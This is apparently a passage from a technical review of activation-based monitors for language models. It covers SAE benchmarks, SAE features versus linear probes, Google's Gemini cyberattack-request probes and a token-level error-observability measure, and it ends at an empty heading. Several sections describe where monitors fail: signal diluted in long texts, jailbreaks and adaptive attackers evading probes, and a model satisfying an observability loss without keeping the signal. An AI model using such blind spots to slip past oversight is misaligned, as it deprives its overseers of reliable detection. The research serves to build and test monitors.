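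False alarms would still be a problem in practice. To catch 95 per cent of the wrong steps, the classifier would also flag 37 per cent of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80 per cent in word problems. The signs of an error differed greatly between types of problem, so a classifier trained on one type may not work on another. Zhao and colleagues think the method takes too much computation for everyday checking and present it mainly as a way to study why reasoning fails. In some cases they corrected a faulty step by changing a single feature identified from the graph.

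Other researchers have applied the idea to different failures. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better connected graphs, while answers that did not follow from the documents had more fragmented ones. The study trained a classifier on this difference. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs for selected sentences of a model's reasoning to detect where the written reasoning differs from the internal computation.

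## Sparse dictionaries as monitors: quality scores and detection accuracy

Attribution graphs use features from sparse dictionaries, which researchers have tested more thoroughly than any other form of sparsity. They have trained hundreds of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), scored their quality in several ways and used their features as detectors on single inputs. These tests can show whether SAEs with better scores are better monitors, and whether any SAE beats a linear probe on the same activations.

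### How researchers score a dictionary

An SAE turns an activation x into a list of feature values h, then turns h back into a reconstruction x̂:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b. In the original design, it minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the values in h),

where λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up to keep h sparse.

The usual quality scores measure the two sides of this trade-off. The first, called L0, is the number of features active on a token, averaged over many tokens. The second is the reconstruction error, often expressed as the share of the activations' variance that the SAE fails to explain. A related score, loss recovered, measures how much the error matters to the language model. Researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction and record the model's loss, H*. They compare it with the loss of the intact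 model, H_orig, and the loss when the activation is set to zero, H₀:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀).

If the intact model has a loss of 3.0, zeroing the activation raises the loss to 10.0, and replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction gives 3.2, then the SAE recovers (3.2 − 10)/(3 − 10), or 97 per cent, of the loss that zeroing added.

Good sparsity and reconstruction scores don't guarantee useful features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature. Each activation would have its own dictionary entry, and nobody would learn anything from the features.

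Researchers therefore also use explanation scores, which test whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict when it is active. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) object that a low score may be the fault of the description rather than the feature. They instead show a judge five passages, four of which activate the feature, and ask which one does not. They judged 56 features themselves and were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. A language model's scores for the same features agreed closely with theirs (rank correlation 0.85). Weak activations were harder to recognise than strong ones.

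An explanation score for a whole SAE is normally an average over its features, which can be misleading about a single input. Suppose a dictionary has 990 readable features, each active on one token in 1,000, and 10 unreadable ones, each active on every second token. Then 99 per cent of the features are readable, but a typical token activates about one readable feature and five unreadable ones, so a person looking at that token would understand only about a sixth of what is active. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it is active, in their 2025 progress report *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They also point out that limiting L0 doesn't prevent this problem, because it limits only the average frequency, and many rare features can offset a few very frequent ones.

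### Better reconstruction, worse features

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test whether the usual scores predict practical usefulness. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, and the average number of active features ranged from 20 to 1,000. They then evaluated the SAEs on eight measures.

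| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model works with the reconstructed activations |
| Explanation score | Whether a description of a feature predicts when it is active |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few features detect a labelled concept |
| Absorption | How often a feature is silent on inputs where its concept is present |
| RAVEL | Whether features can change one fact about a thing and leave the others alone |
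| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge but spares the rest |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant trait |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one concept's features damages only that concept's probe |

The rankings often differed between measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features at the same time, reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP in the usual range of L0. Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than p-annealing SAEs but had more absorption. The original ReLU design recovered the least loss but did best on single-feature probing, at an L0 above 200.

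Increasing the dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved loss recovered and explanation scores. But it worsened absorption in every design (only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs) and lowered SCR scores in most.

Absorption is especially relevant to monitoring because the pressure towards sparsity makes a feature fail on particular inputs. Suppose an SAE has one feature for mammals and another for pigs. A text about a pig should activate both, but the sparsity penalty favours activating only one. Training can therefore build "mammal" into the pig feature and leave the mammal feature inactive on pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might be active on 95 per cent of such words and inactive on an arbitrary 5 per cent. A monitor based on it would miss those 5 per cent, even though the feature's description was right and its average accuracy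 high.

### An audit of the benchmark

SAEBench's own measures turned out to vary in quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six SAEBench tests in three ways.

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. With 50 features removed, the TPP score averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. If two SAEs were scored once each, their scores would have to differ by 0.083, nearly the whole average score, for us to be confident that the difference was real. Explanation scores varied much less between runs, so a difference of 0.016 would be enough.

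Chanin next used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features to measure how well each of 35 SAEs had recovered those features. With ten features removed, TPP scores had almost no correlation with recovery, and SCR scored a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features removed, SCR tended to give better SAEs lower scores (the rank correlation was −0.64). Sparse probing scores tracked recovery reasonably well.

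Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly during training. With 500 features removed, SCR and TPP both fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, using three random seeds for each, and could distinguish the variants with any confidence on only seven of 34 scores: four reconstruction scores, one RAVEL score, and two scores from a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

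Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, which would leave less evidence for SAEBench's reversals. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs would then rest mainly on RAVEL, which did fairly well in Chanin's audit, and on absorption, which Chanin did not examine. The clearest harm from larger dictionaries and the difference between Gated and p-annealing SAEs also depend on absorption. The ReLU design's lead in single-feature probing is doubtful, because Karvonen and colleagues found that these scores fell in a narrow range and Chanin estimated that two individual scores must differ by at least 0.035 to be distinguishable.

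The broader conclusion that better reconstruction doesn't reliably bring better features still holds, but in a weaker form. When Chanin compared very different SAEs, the measures broadly agreed on their ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. Among similar SAEs, the correlation was only 0.08. A large difference in quality may therefore show up on several measures, but a small gain on one is weak evidence of gains on the others. A newer concern is that trained SAEs may not be necessary for good scores. Chanin cites experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched trained ones on explanation scores, sparse probing and causal editing.

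### Readable features and useful features

Explanation scores come closer than reconstruction to measuring what a human monitor would need. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores predict how well features work for steering. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream, for example to make the model talk about cake. A language model then rates the output from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

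Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models and compared each SAE's explanation score with how well it steered. The rank correlation between the two, Kendall's tau, was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that the SAE with the higher explanation score also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent if the scores were unrelated.

The relationship between readability and steering varied with the number of active features. Tau was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features and −0.22 among those with about 520, though the second value was not clearly different from zero. Readability therefore seems to be a better guide to steering when the features are very sparse, but each group contained only 15 SAEs.

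Not every readable feature is good for steering, so Wang and colleagues also selected the features whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by an average of 53 per cent over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, the correlation between explanation scores and steering scores fell to about zero.

Ke and colleagues' work on tool misuse suggests that steering is a different task from detection. A study of very large activations allows a more direct comparison between explanation scores and detection.

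Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a few unusually large activation values that many language models produce at certain positions. These values can put almost all the variance in a layer along its first principal component. If that component holds a share w of the variance and an SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

total variance unexplained ≈ (1 − w) × variance unexplained in the other directions.

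When w = 0.99, an SAE that misses 30 per cent of the variance in all other directions still explains 99.7 per cent of the total. Delisle and Tan found a more extreme case in Qwen2.5-7B, where an SAE explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance in the other directions. An SAE can therefore have an excellent reconstruction score and still lose much of what distinguishes one ordinary input from another.

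The dominant component also distorted feature importance. Delisle and Tan ablated GPT-2's SAE features one at a time and ranked them by the increase in loss. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another SAE trained from a different random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Many of the "most important" features were arbitrary pieces of the same large component, so they would make a poor list of features to monitor.

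To fix this, they removed this component before training the SAE and added it back after reconstruction. They measured how well descriptions of the 100 most important features predicted when those features were active. The scores rose in five of eight models, regardless of which of two language models wrote the descriptions. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the AUROC rose from 0.551 to 0.732 with one and from 0.669 to 0.743 with the other. Scores fell in two models and rose slightly in the remaining one.

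Detection accuracy hardly changed. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 features to recognise sentiment, emotion and news topics. In every model, average accuracy across four tasks changed by less than one percentage point, although accuracy on individual tasks rose or fell by up to about three points. The classifiers used the features that carried the most information about the labels, while the other test used the 100 most important features, so the more readable features may have had little to do with these tasks.

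Conversely, detection can improve while explanation scores barely change. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) changed how an SAE's active features are selected, using cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. On Qwen3-8B, the single-feature probing score rose from 0.667 to about 0.81, an increase roughly four times the smallest difference that Chanin considered reliable for this kind of test. Explanation scores stayed between 19 and 21 per cent. These two results make it hard to use explanation scores as a substitute for testing detection.

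### SAE features against ordinary probes

Sparse features are worth using in a monitor only if they beat a classifier trained directly on the activations. Comparing one SAE with another doesn't test this. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the most extensive comparison with such classifiers in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, including recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and text written by ChatGPT.

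For each task, they recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text and passed them through an SAE. They ranked the features by how much their average values differed between positive and negative examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a linear probe on them. The alternatives were five standard kinds of classifier using the original activations, including linear probes, small neural networks and a classifier that first applied PCA.

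SAE probes were bound to win some tasks by luck, so looking only at those wins could be misleading. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated someone choosing a monitor in practice. They picked the classifier with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the choices. If SAE probes were useful, the second test AUROC would be higher on average.

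With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, since an SAE discards some information. They thought sparse features would help when the training data were poor, because a probe that chooses among a few meaningful features has fewer ways to go wrong. They tested four such conditions:

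- With scarce data, they trained on as few as two examples.
- With imbalanced data, the positive class made up between 5 and 95 per cent of the examples.
- With noisy labels, they reversed up to half of the training labels.
- With shifted data, the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the conditions. In the last two, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

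A readable feature can mislead when the data shifts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection of the phrase "living room", which one SAE feature seemed to represent exactly. That feature alone scored an AUROC of 0.99 on English text. When they translated the test texts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not activate on the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limit.

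They also found that, for a given dictionary size, less sparse SAEs (those with a higher L0) made better probes. Probes that used more features did better than those that used fewer, but the number of features in the whole dictionary mattered little. So in these experiments, the network-wide sparsity figure did carry some information about detection, but sparser dictionaries did worse, which is the opposite of what people hope for. Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones, though the improvement was not statistically significant.

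A reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's post on these results, objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse than an ordinary probe in this comparison, because a model may not represent every concept with a few features at the one layer they tested. An ordinary probe can still combine hundreds of weakly related signals, while a probe limited to 16 features cannot. Another commenter agreed that testing several layers would be fairer but doubted that it would make much difference. The objection is a good reason not to use the results to judge whether SAEs find real concepts. It is a weaker defence of using SAEs as monitors, because a monitor has to detect what its users care about, whether or not the network represents it with a few features.

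### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues ran a similar comparison on one safety task, detecting harmful user requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected SAE features to do well on unfamiliar data, because a probe with few inputs should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. To test this, they trained probes on some jailbreaks (ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards) and tested them on others. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking the model only to find synonyms for words in a dangerous text.

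A linear probe on the ordinary activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single SAE feature was usually much worse. Probes using about 20 features matched the linear probe on familiar data but did worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

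Part of the problem was that SAEs discard information. Smith and colleagues trained another linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Its AUROC was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations when tested on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. With an SAE trained further on conversations, the gap on unfamiliar data was 0.039.

The linear probe succeeded partly because of the SAE, though. Smith and colleagues inspected the SAE features that separated harmful from harmless requests and found one for question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have learned to separate the two by punctuation. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe more than the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAE features to find similar flaws in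 their datasets, then showed that ordinary probes could reveal them too. The SAE made the flaws easier to find because tools for browsing its features already existed.

### Where sparse features won

Some comparisons have favoured SAEs, but most of their advantages shrank when the alternatives improved. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE features were slightly better than ordinary activations at detecting misuse related to biology. They took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, which helps when the evidence is scattered over many tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 tasks, and SAE probes beat ordinary last-token classifiers 19.6 per cent of the time. When the SAE probes also used only the last token, they won 2.2 per cent of the time. Kantamneni and colleagues then added to the comparison an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and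 the SAE probes' win rate dropped from 19.6 to 8.7 per cent. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make the more general point in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that whether a concept counts as monitorable depends on the class of monitors considered.

In a second case, the grammar task, Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to check the dataset's labels, and the majority disagreed with 25 per cent of them. On the examples with disputed labels, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the language models considerably more often than the ordinary probe did. But the two had about the same accuracy across all the corrected labels, so the feature must have done worse than the probe on examples whose original labels were right. The feature would still be useful for finding suspicious labels.

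SAEs also did worse at detection in a test from October 2026. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compared single SAE features with single coordinates from a singular value decomposition. It used 600 labelled texts to pick the best feature or coordinate for each class, then tested it on 1,200 others. The coordinates had a higher AUROC in all 18 settings, by between 0.0002 and 0.18, although the SAEs had an advantage in reconstruction.

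The choice of coordinates still matters. Karvonen and colleagues found that single SAE features were clearly better than single channels of the residual stream, which scored 0.65 on Gemma 2 2B. A sparse dictionary is only one way to improve on the original channels.

Zhao and colleagues' detector of faulty reasoning steps is the clearest success for sparse features since these comparisons. It used the structure of attribution graphs, not just a list of active features, and it predicted the model's own mistakes, whereas most of the SAE probe tests described above concern properties of the text.

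### Probes in use at Google

Smith and colleagues concluded that linear probes could already monitor models with little compute, and Google has since put probes into use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes how Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the monitors that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. The probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the request, not the model's answer.

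Harmful requests in this area can closely resemble ordinary security work, so false alarms are a serious problem. Long requests are another, because a simple linear probe scores each token and averages the scores over the whole text. Suppose that 20 tokens of an attack score 6 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any text with an average above zero. In a 100-token request, the average is (120 − 80)/100 = 0.4, so the probe catches the attack. If the same 20 tokens appear in a 1,000-token request, the average is (120 − 980)/1,000 = −0.86, so the probe misses it.

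Training on long texts would help, but Kramár and colleagues found that it raised training costs more than tenfold. They instead changed how the probe combines its scores. One version, MultiMax, learns several scoring rules, takes the highest token score under each rule and adds these scores together. In the example, the highest score is 6 however long the text is. Another version takes a weighted average of the scores within a moving window of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so an isolated token with a high score has less influence.

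Kramár and colleagues measured errors separately for nine kinds of input. The table shows which kinds they used for training the probes, for setting the thresholds and for testing.

| Kind of input | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary short requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless: short requests that resemble attacks | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless: conversations that resemble attacks | yes | no | yes |
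| Harmless: long texts from random traffic | no | no | yes |
| Attacks: short requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks: conversations | yes | no | yes |
| Attacks: long texts | no | no | yes |
| Attacks: known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks: jailbreaks generated by automated testing | no | no | yes |

Even where a kind of input appears in every column, the prompts differed between columns, and the test prompts came from a different source. A high validation score therefore did not guarantee a high test score.

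Probes with the older designs generalised poorly from short training texts to long ones. The new designs largely solved this problem, but good performance across the other kinds of input also required varied training data. Conversations and jailbreaks remained difficult. The probes did not substantially reduce the success of attackers who kept adapting their prompts to evade them.

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of false alarms and missed attacks on the validation data, with the greatest weight on false alarms for ordinary requests. They also trained probes from many random starting points and used the validation data to select among them. This improved performance on the test data too, because probes with the same design could differ considerably. The selection relied on errors on labelled examples, which are what matter for a monitor, and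 did not need a score for how readable or sparse the activations were.

The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro at classifying the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends the uncertain cases to a language model. When about 8 per cent of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, this system had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

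## Direct measurement of error signals, token by token

Google's probes detect harmful requests, not the model's own mistakes. Carmichael scored single tokens in 25 models to test whether activations reveal those mistakes, and whether they reveal more in some models than in others. His measure, observability, is how much the activations show about mistakes beyond what output confidence already shows.

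### How the measure works

The procedure has four steps.

1. The model reads Wikipedia articles. For each token, Carmichael's program records the loss, the output confidence, the activations at one layer, and their norm (the overall length of the activation vector).
2. A linear formula predicts each token's loss from confidence and norm. A token gets the label 1 if its actual loss is higher than predicted, and 0 otherwise.
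3. A linear probe learns to predict this label from the layer's activations.
4. On other articles, a partial rank correlation measures how well the probe's scores track the loss once confidence and norm have explained what they can.

Suppose the model gives its top-ranked next token a probability of 0.7, and the formula predicts a loss of 0.8. If that token is correct, the loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 and the label is 0. If the correct token is one the model gave a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3 and the label is 1. Confidence is 0.7 in both cases, so the probe must use some other difference to distinguish them.

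The last step replaces every quantity with its rank, so that only the order of the tokens matters. With lack of confidence as the only control, the partial correlation is

(r_sl − r_sc × r_lc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_lc²)),

where r_sl is the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, r_sc the one between the score and lack of confidence, and r_lc the one between the loss and lack of confidence. If these are 0.55, 0.5 and 0.8, the result is 0.15/0.52, or about 0.29. If r_sl were only 0.40, the result would be zero, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 is the correlation we would expect if the probe knew nothing about the loss except through confidence.

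Part of the loss is unavoidable because even a perfect model often can't tell which word a writer will choose next. Carmichael says his definition of decision quality covers only how well a model predicts the next word, not reasoning or truth.

### What remains after confidence

The table shows how the correlation between the probe's score and the loss shrinks as Carmichael adds controls, ending with the entropy of the model's output.

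| Controls | GPT-2 Small | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Confidence | 0.283 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Confidence and norm | 0.282 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Confidence, norm and entropy | 0.196 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

On GPT-2 Small, controlling for confidence removed about half of the raw correlation, and also controlling for the norm removed almost none of the rest. Across 13 models, the two controls together removed an average of 58 per cent. A probe that seems to predict errors well may therefore mostly detect information already available from the output, and many studies of such probes don't check for this.

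The remaining signal on GPT-2 Small is weak but real. When Carmichael trained probes on shuffled labels, the partial correlation averaged 0.014. Training the probe on the true labels 20 times from different starting points gave values between 0.279 and 0.284. With nonlinear controls for confidence and norm, the partial correlation was 0.289, so the signal isn't just badly calibrated confidence.

Anyone who has the model's full output probabilities can compute entropy as easily as confidence, so the last row is arguably the fairer estimate of what a monitor gains from the activations. For Qwen 2.5 7B, that estimate is 0.103, less than half the figure with the standard controls.

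Carmichael also tried a stronger control, a small network trained to predict the loss from the last layer's activations. On GPT-2 Small, the correlation at layer 8 fell from 0.290 to 0.099. In GPT-2 XL, which has about 12 times as many parameters, the total signal was the same, but 0.174 remained after this control. The larger model's middle layers therefore seem to hold more information about its errors that these predictors can't recover from the last layer.

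### Counting active units, and a learned direction

Carmichael directly tested whether sparse activity on a token in GPT-2 Small is related to the token's loss. He compared the learned probe with four simple statistics of the same token's activations, using confidence and norm as controls.

| Signal on each token | Partial correlation with loss |
|---|---|
| Sum of squared activations | −0.010 |
| Active ratio (share of units that are active) | −0.057 |
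| Entropy of the activations | −0.110 |
| Norm of the activations | −0.002 |
| Learned linear probe | 0.282 |

The norm is itself one of the controls, so its result had to be close to zero, and the sum of squares measures much the same thing. The other two rows are more informative. The active ratio, which is the complement of activation sparsity on that input, predicts the loss very poorly. The entropy of the activations predicts it slightly better. Its negative sign doesn't matter, because a monitor could reverse the ranking, but its strength is still well under half that of the probe.

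On this model, counting active units would therefore give a monitor almost no information about errors beyond what confidence provides. However, the active ratio is a per-token value, and GPT-2 is a dense model that wasn't trained to be sparse. The result doesn't show whether a network with sparser activations on average would be easier or harder to monitor.

The probe's direction is almost perpendicular to the first principal component of the activations (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.002), and the top ten components together account for 3.7 per cent of it. Carmichael concludes that the error signal lies in directions with little variance, as in the two-coordinate example, and that a low-rank approximation that keeps only the main components would miss it.

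This is suggestive, but the figures are weaker evidence than they look. A random direction in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would have about 1.3 per cent of its squared length in any ten components, so the probe's direction is closer to the top ten than a random one would be. But a probe needs only a small weight to use a coordinate that varies a lot. If two coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 contribute equally to a probe's score, their weights might be 0.1 and 10. The cosine between the probe's direction and the first coordinate would then be only 0.01, even though that coordinate supplies half of the score's variation. Training a new probe on the top ten components alone would be a more direct test.

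A sparse dictionary lost some of the signal too. A probe on a sparse autoencoder's 24,576 features reached 0.255, while the ordinary probe reached 0.290 with only 768 inputs. The ordinary probe also did better in most of the other comparisons between the two, though here the dictionary kept nearly nine tenths of the signal.

GPT-2 makes little use of the direction. Removing it from the activations at layer 8 raised the loss by 0.010, which is twice the increase from removing a random direction but only 1/57 of the increase from removing the direction that carries confidence. As in the work on tool misuse, a signal can help a monitor even if the network makes little use of it.

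### The same training data, different signals

To compare networks, Carmichael used Pythia, a series of language models that share a tokenizer, a training procedure and a large training dataset, the Pile. He also included a version of the 1.4B model trained on the Pile with duplicate texts removed.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Observability | After the last-layer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
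| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, duplicates removed | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three models with 24 layers and 16 heads have much lower observability than the rest, which Carmichael calls a collapse. No layer of these models gave a strong signal, and small nonlinear probes didn't recover one. Size can't explain the pattern, since the 1B model didn't collapse even though its size is between those of two models that did.

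Better prediction does not bring better observability either. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. The 1.4B model has a lower perplexity than the 1B model (18.4 versus 20.6), but its activations contain less information about its errors (an observability of 0.106 versus 0.246).

It is less clear that the combination of 24 layers and 16 heads causes the collapse. No other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't separate depth from head count. Carmichael calculates that if the eight sizes were interchangeable, the two with this combination would have a 1 in 28 chance of being the lowest. But the 2.8B and 6.9B models also have the same number of layers and heads as each other, and a collapse in that pair would have looked just as striking. The chance that either pair would be the lowest is 2 in 28, or about 7 per cent. The version trained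 on data without duplicates adds support, although it has the same architecture as the ordinary 1.4B model and very similar training data.

Pythia's developers also published copies of the models saved during training, which let Carmichael measure the signal at ten points in training. The table shows seven of them.

| Training step | Observability, 1B | Perplexity, 1B | Observability, 1.4B | Perplexity, 1.4B |
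|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 1,425 | 0.297 | 1,661 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 139 | 0.314 | 136 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 27.8 | 0.123 | 25.4 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 25.1 | 0.113 | 22.5 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 22.9 | 0.214 | 20.6 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 20.4 | 0.125 | 18.4 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.246 | 20.6 | 0.106 | 18.4 |

Both models had a strong signal early on, when they were still poor at predicting text. It weakened in both by step 16,000, then returned in the 1B model but mostly not in the 1.4B model. The larger model's architecture can therefore support the signal, but training removed it while prediction kept improving.

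The measure also changes considerably during training. Carmichael treats values of 0.15 or less as collapsed and values from about 0.21 as healthy. By that standard, the 1.4B model was healthy at step 64,000 and the 1B model was collapsed at step 16,000. The reported margins of error, at most 0.017 in this table, don't cover such changes because they come from retraining the probe, not the language model. Comparing several training runs of each design would be more convincing.

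### Other model families

The pattern changes outside Pythia. Five Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 14B parameters, had observabilities between 0.214 and 0.275. Llama 3.2 1B reached 0.286, but Llama 3.2 3B reached only 0.091 and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.093. Neither of the collapsed Llama models has 24 layers and 16 heads.

Mistral 7B reached 0.313 with the same width and the same number of layers and heads as Llama 3.1 8B. So these features of the architecture do not determine observability by themselves, despite the title of Carmichael's paper. He accepts that the training procedure also matters, and presents the comparisons between model families as observational. Instruction tuning changed the figure little in most models.

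Some differences between models can come from the measurement. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, observability stayed near 0.15 with up to 450 probe training tokens per activation dimension and rose to 0.215 at 600. With less data, the model would have appeared close to collapse. Carmichael reports that the collapsed models stayed collapsed even with large amounts of data. Gemma 3 1B had the highest observability of any model, 0.388, but an untrained random probe on it scored 0.213, so he regards the result as an artefact.

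Carmichael's results show that monitorability can differ widely between networks of similar size and ability. They don't show whether any of the four properties, as usually measured, would predict the difference, because he did not calculate each model's average sparsity, rank or modularity and compare them with its observability. The models are public, so other researchers could make that comparison.

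One possible response to a collapse is to train for observability directly. Carmichael tried this on Qwen 2.5 0.5B by adding a loss term that rewarded a readable error signal at one layer. Perplexity improved, but observability fell from 0.126 (measured with less data than before) to nearly zero. He suspects that the model satisfied the extra term without keeping the signal.

### Errors caught beyond confidence

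Carmichael counted exclusive catches because a partial correlation doesn't show how many more errors a monitor would catch. Exclusive catches are errors (tokens with above-median loss) that the probe flags but output confidence misses when both flag the same share of tokens. The table gives them as a percentage of all errors.

| Model | Observability | 5% flagged | 10% flagged | 20% flagged | 30% flagged |
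|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 7.3 | 11.4 | 14.5 | 12.6 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.290 | 6.6 | 10.3 | 14.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 13.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.214 | 6.3 | 10.4 | 13.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | 5.9 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| Random flags, lowest possible | – | 4.5 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The last row follows from the set-up. Half of all tokens are errors, so if confidence flags a share f of the tokens, it catches at most 2f of the errors. A monitor that flags the same share of tokens at random therefore adds at least f × (1 − 2f) of all errors to those that confidence catches. With f = 0.1, that is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 per cent.

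Carmichael's exact calculation for GPT-2 Small puts the exclusive catch rate of random flags at 8.1 per cent when 10 per cent of tokens are flagged and 13.0 per cent when 20 per cent are. The probe beat these rates by only 2.3 and 1.4 percentage points, so random flags would have achieved most of its exclusive catch rate.

Observability also made little difference to the catches. Qwen 2.5 7B has almost three times the observability of Llama 3.1 8B, but at a flag rate of 10 per cent their exclusive catches were 9.8 and 9.7 per cent. Llama 3.2 3B did worse, and at two flag rates its share of exclusive catches fell below the lowest possible figure for random flags. A probe that mostly agrees with the confidence monitor has few exclusive catches even when its flags are right, and an exact copy of the monitor would have none, so this result doesn't show that the probe's flags were worse than random.

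The random figures also show how well confidence did on GPT-2 Small. Random flags on 10 per cent of tokens should catch about 10 per cent of the errors that confidence missed. They exclusively caught 8.1 per cent of all errors, so confidence must have missed about 81 per cent and caught about 19 per cent, out of a possible 20 per cent at that flag rate. At a flag rate of 20 per cent, it caught 35 per cent out of a possible 40 per cent.

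Adding the probe's flags to those of confidence, with each monitor flagging 10 per cent of tokens, raises the share of errors caught from 19 to about 29 per cent. Lowering the threshold for confidence until it flags 20 per cent of tokens raises the share to 35 per cent. The comparison is rough, and it slightly favours confidence because the two monitors flag some of the same tokens and so together flag less than 20 per cent. Still, it gives no evidence that adding the probe is better than flagging more tokens with confidence.

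### Answers to questions

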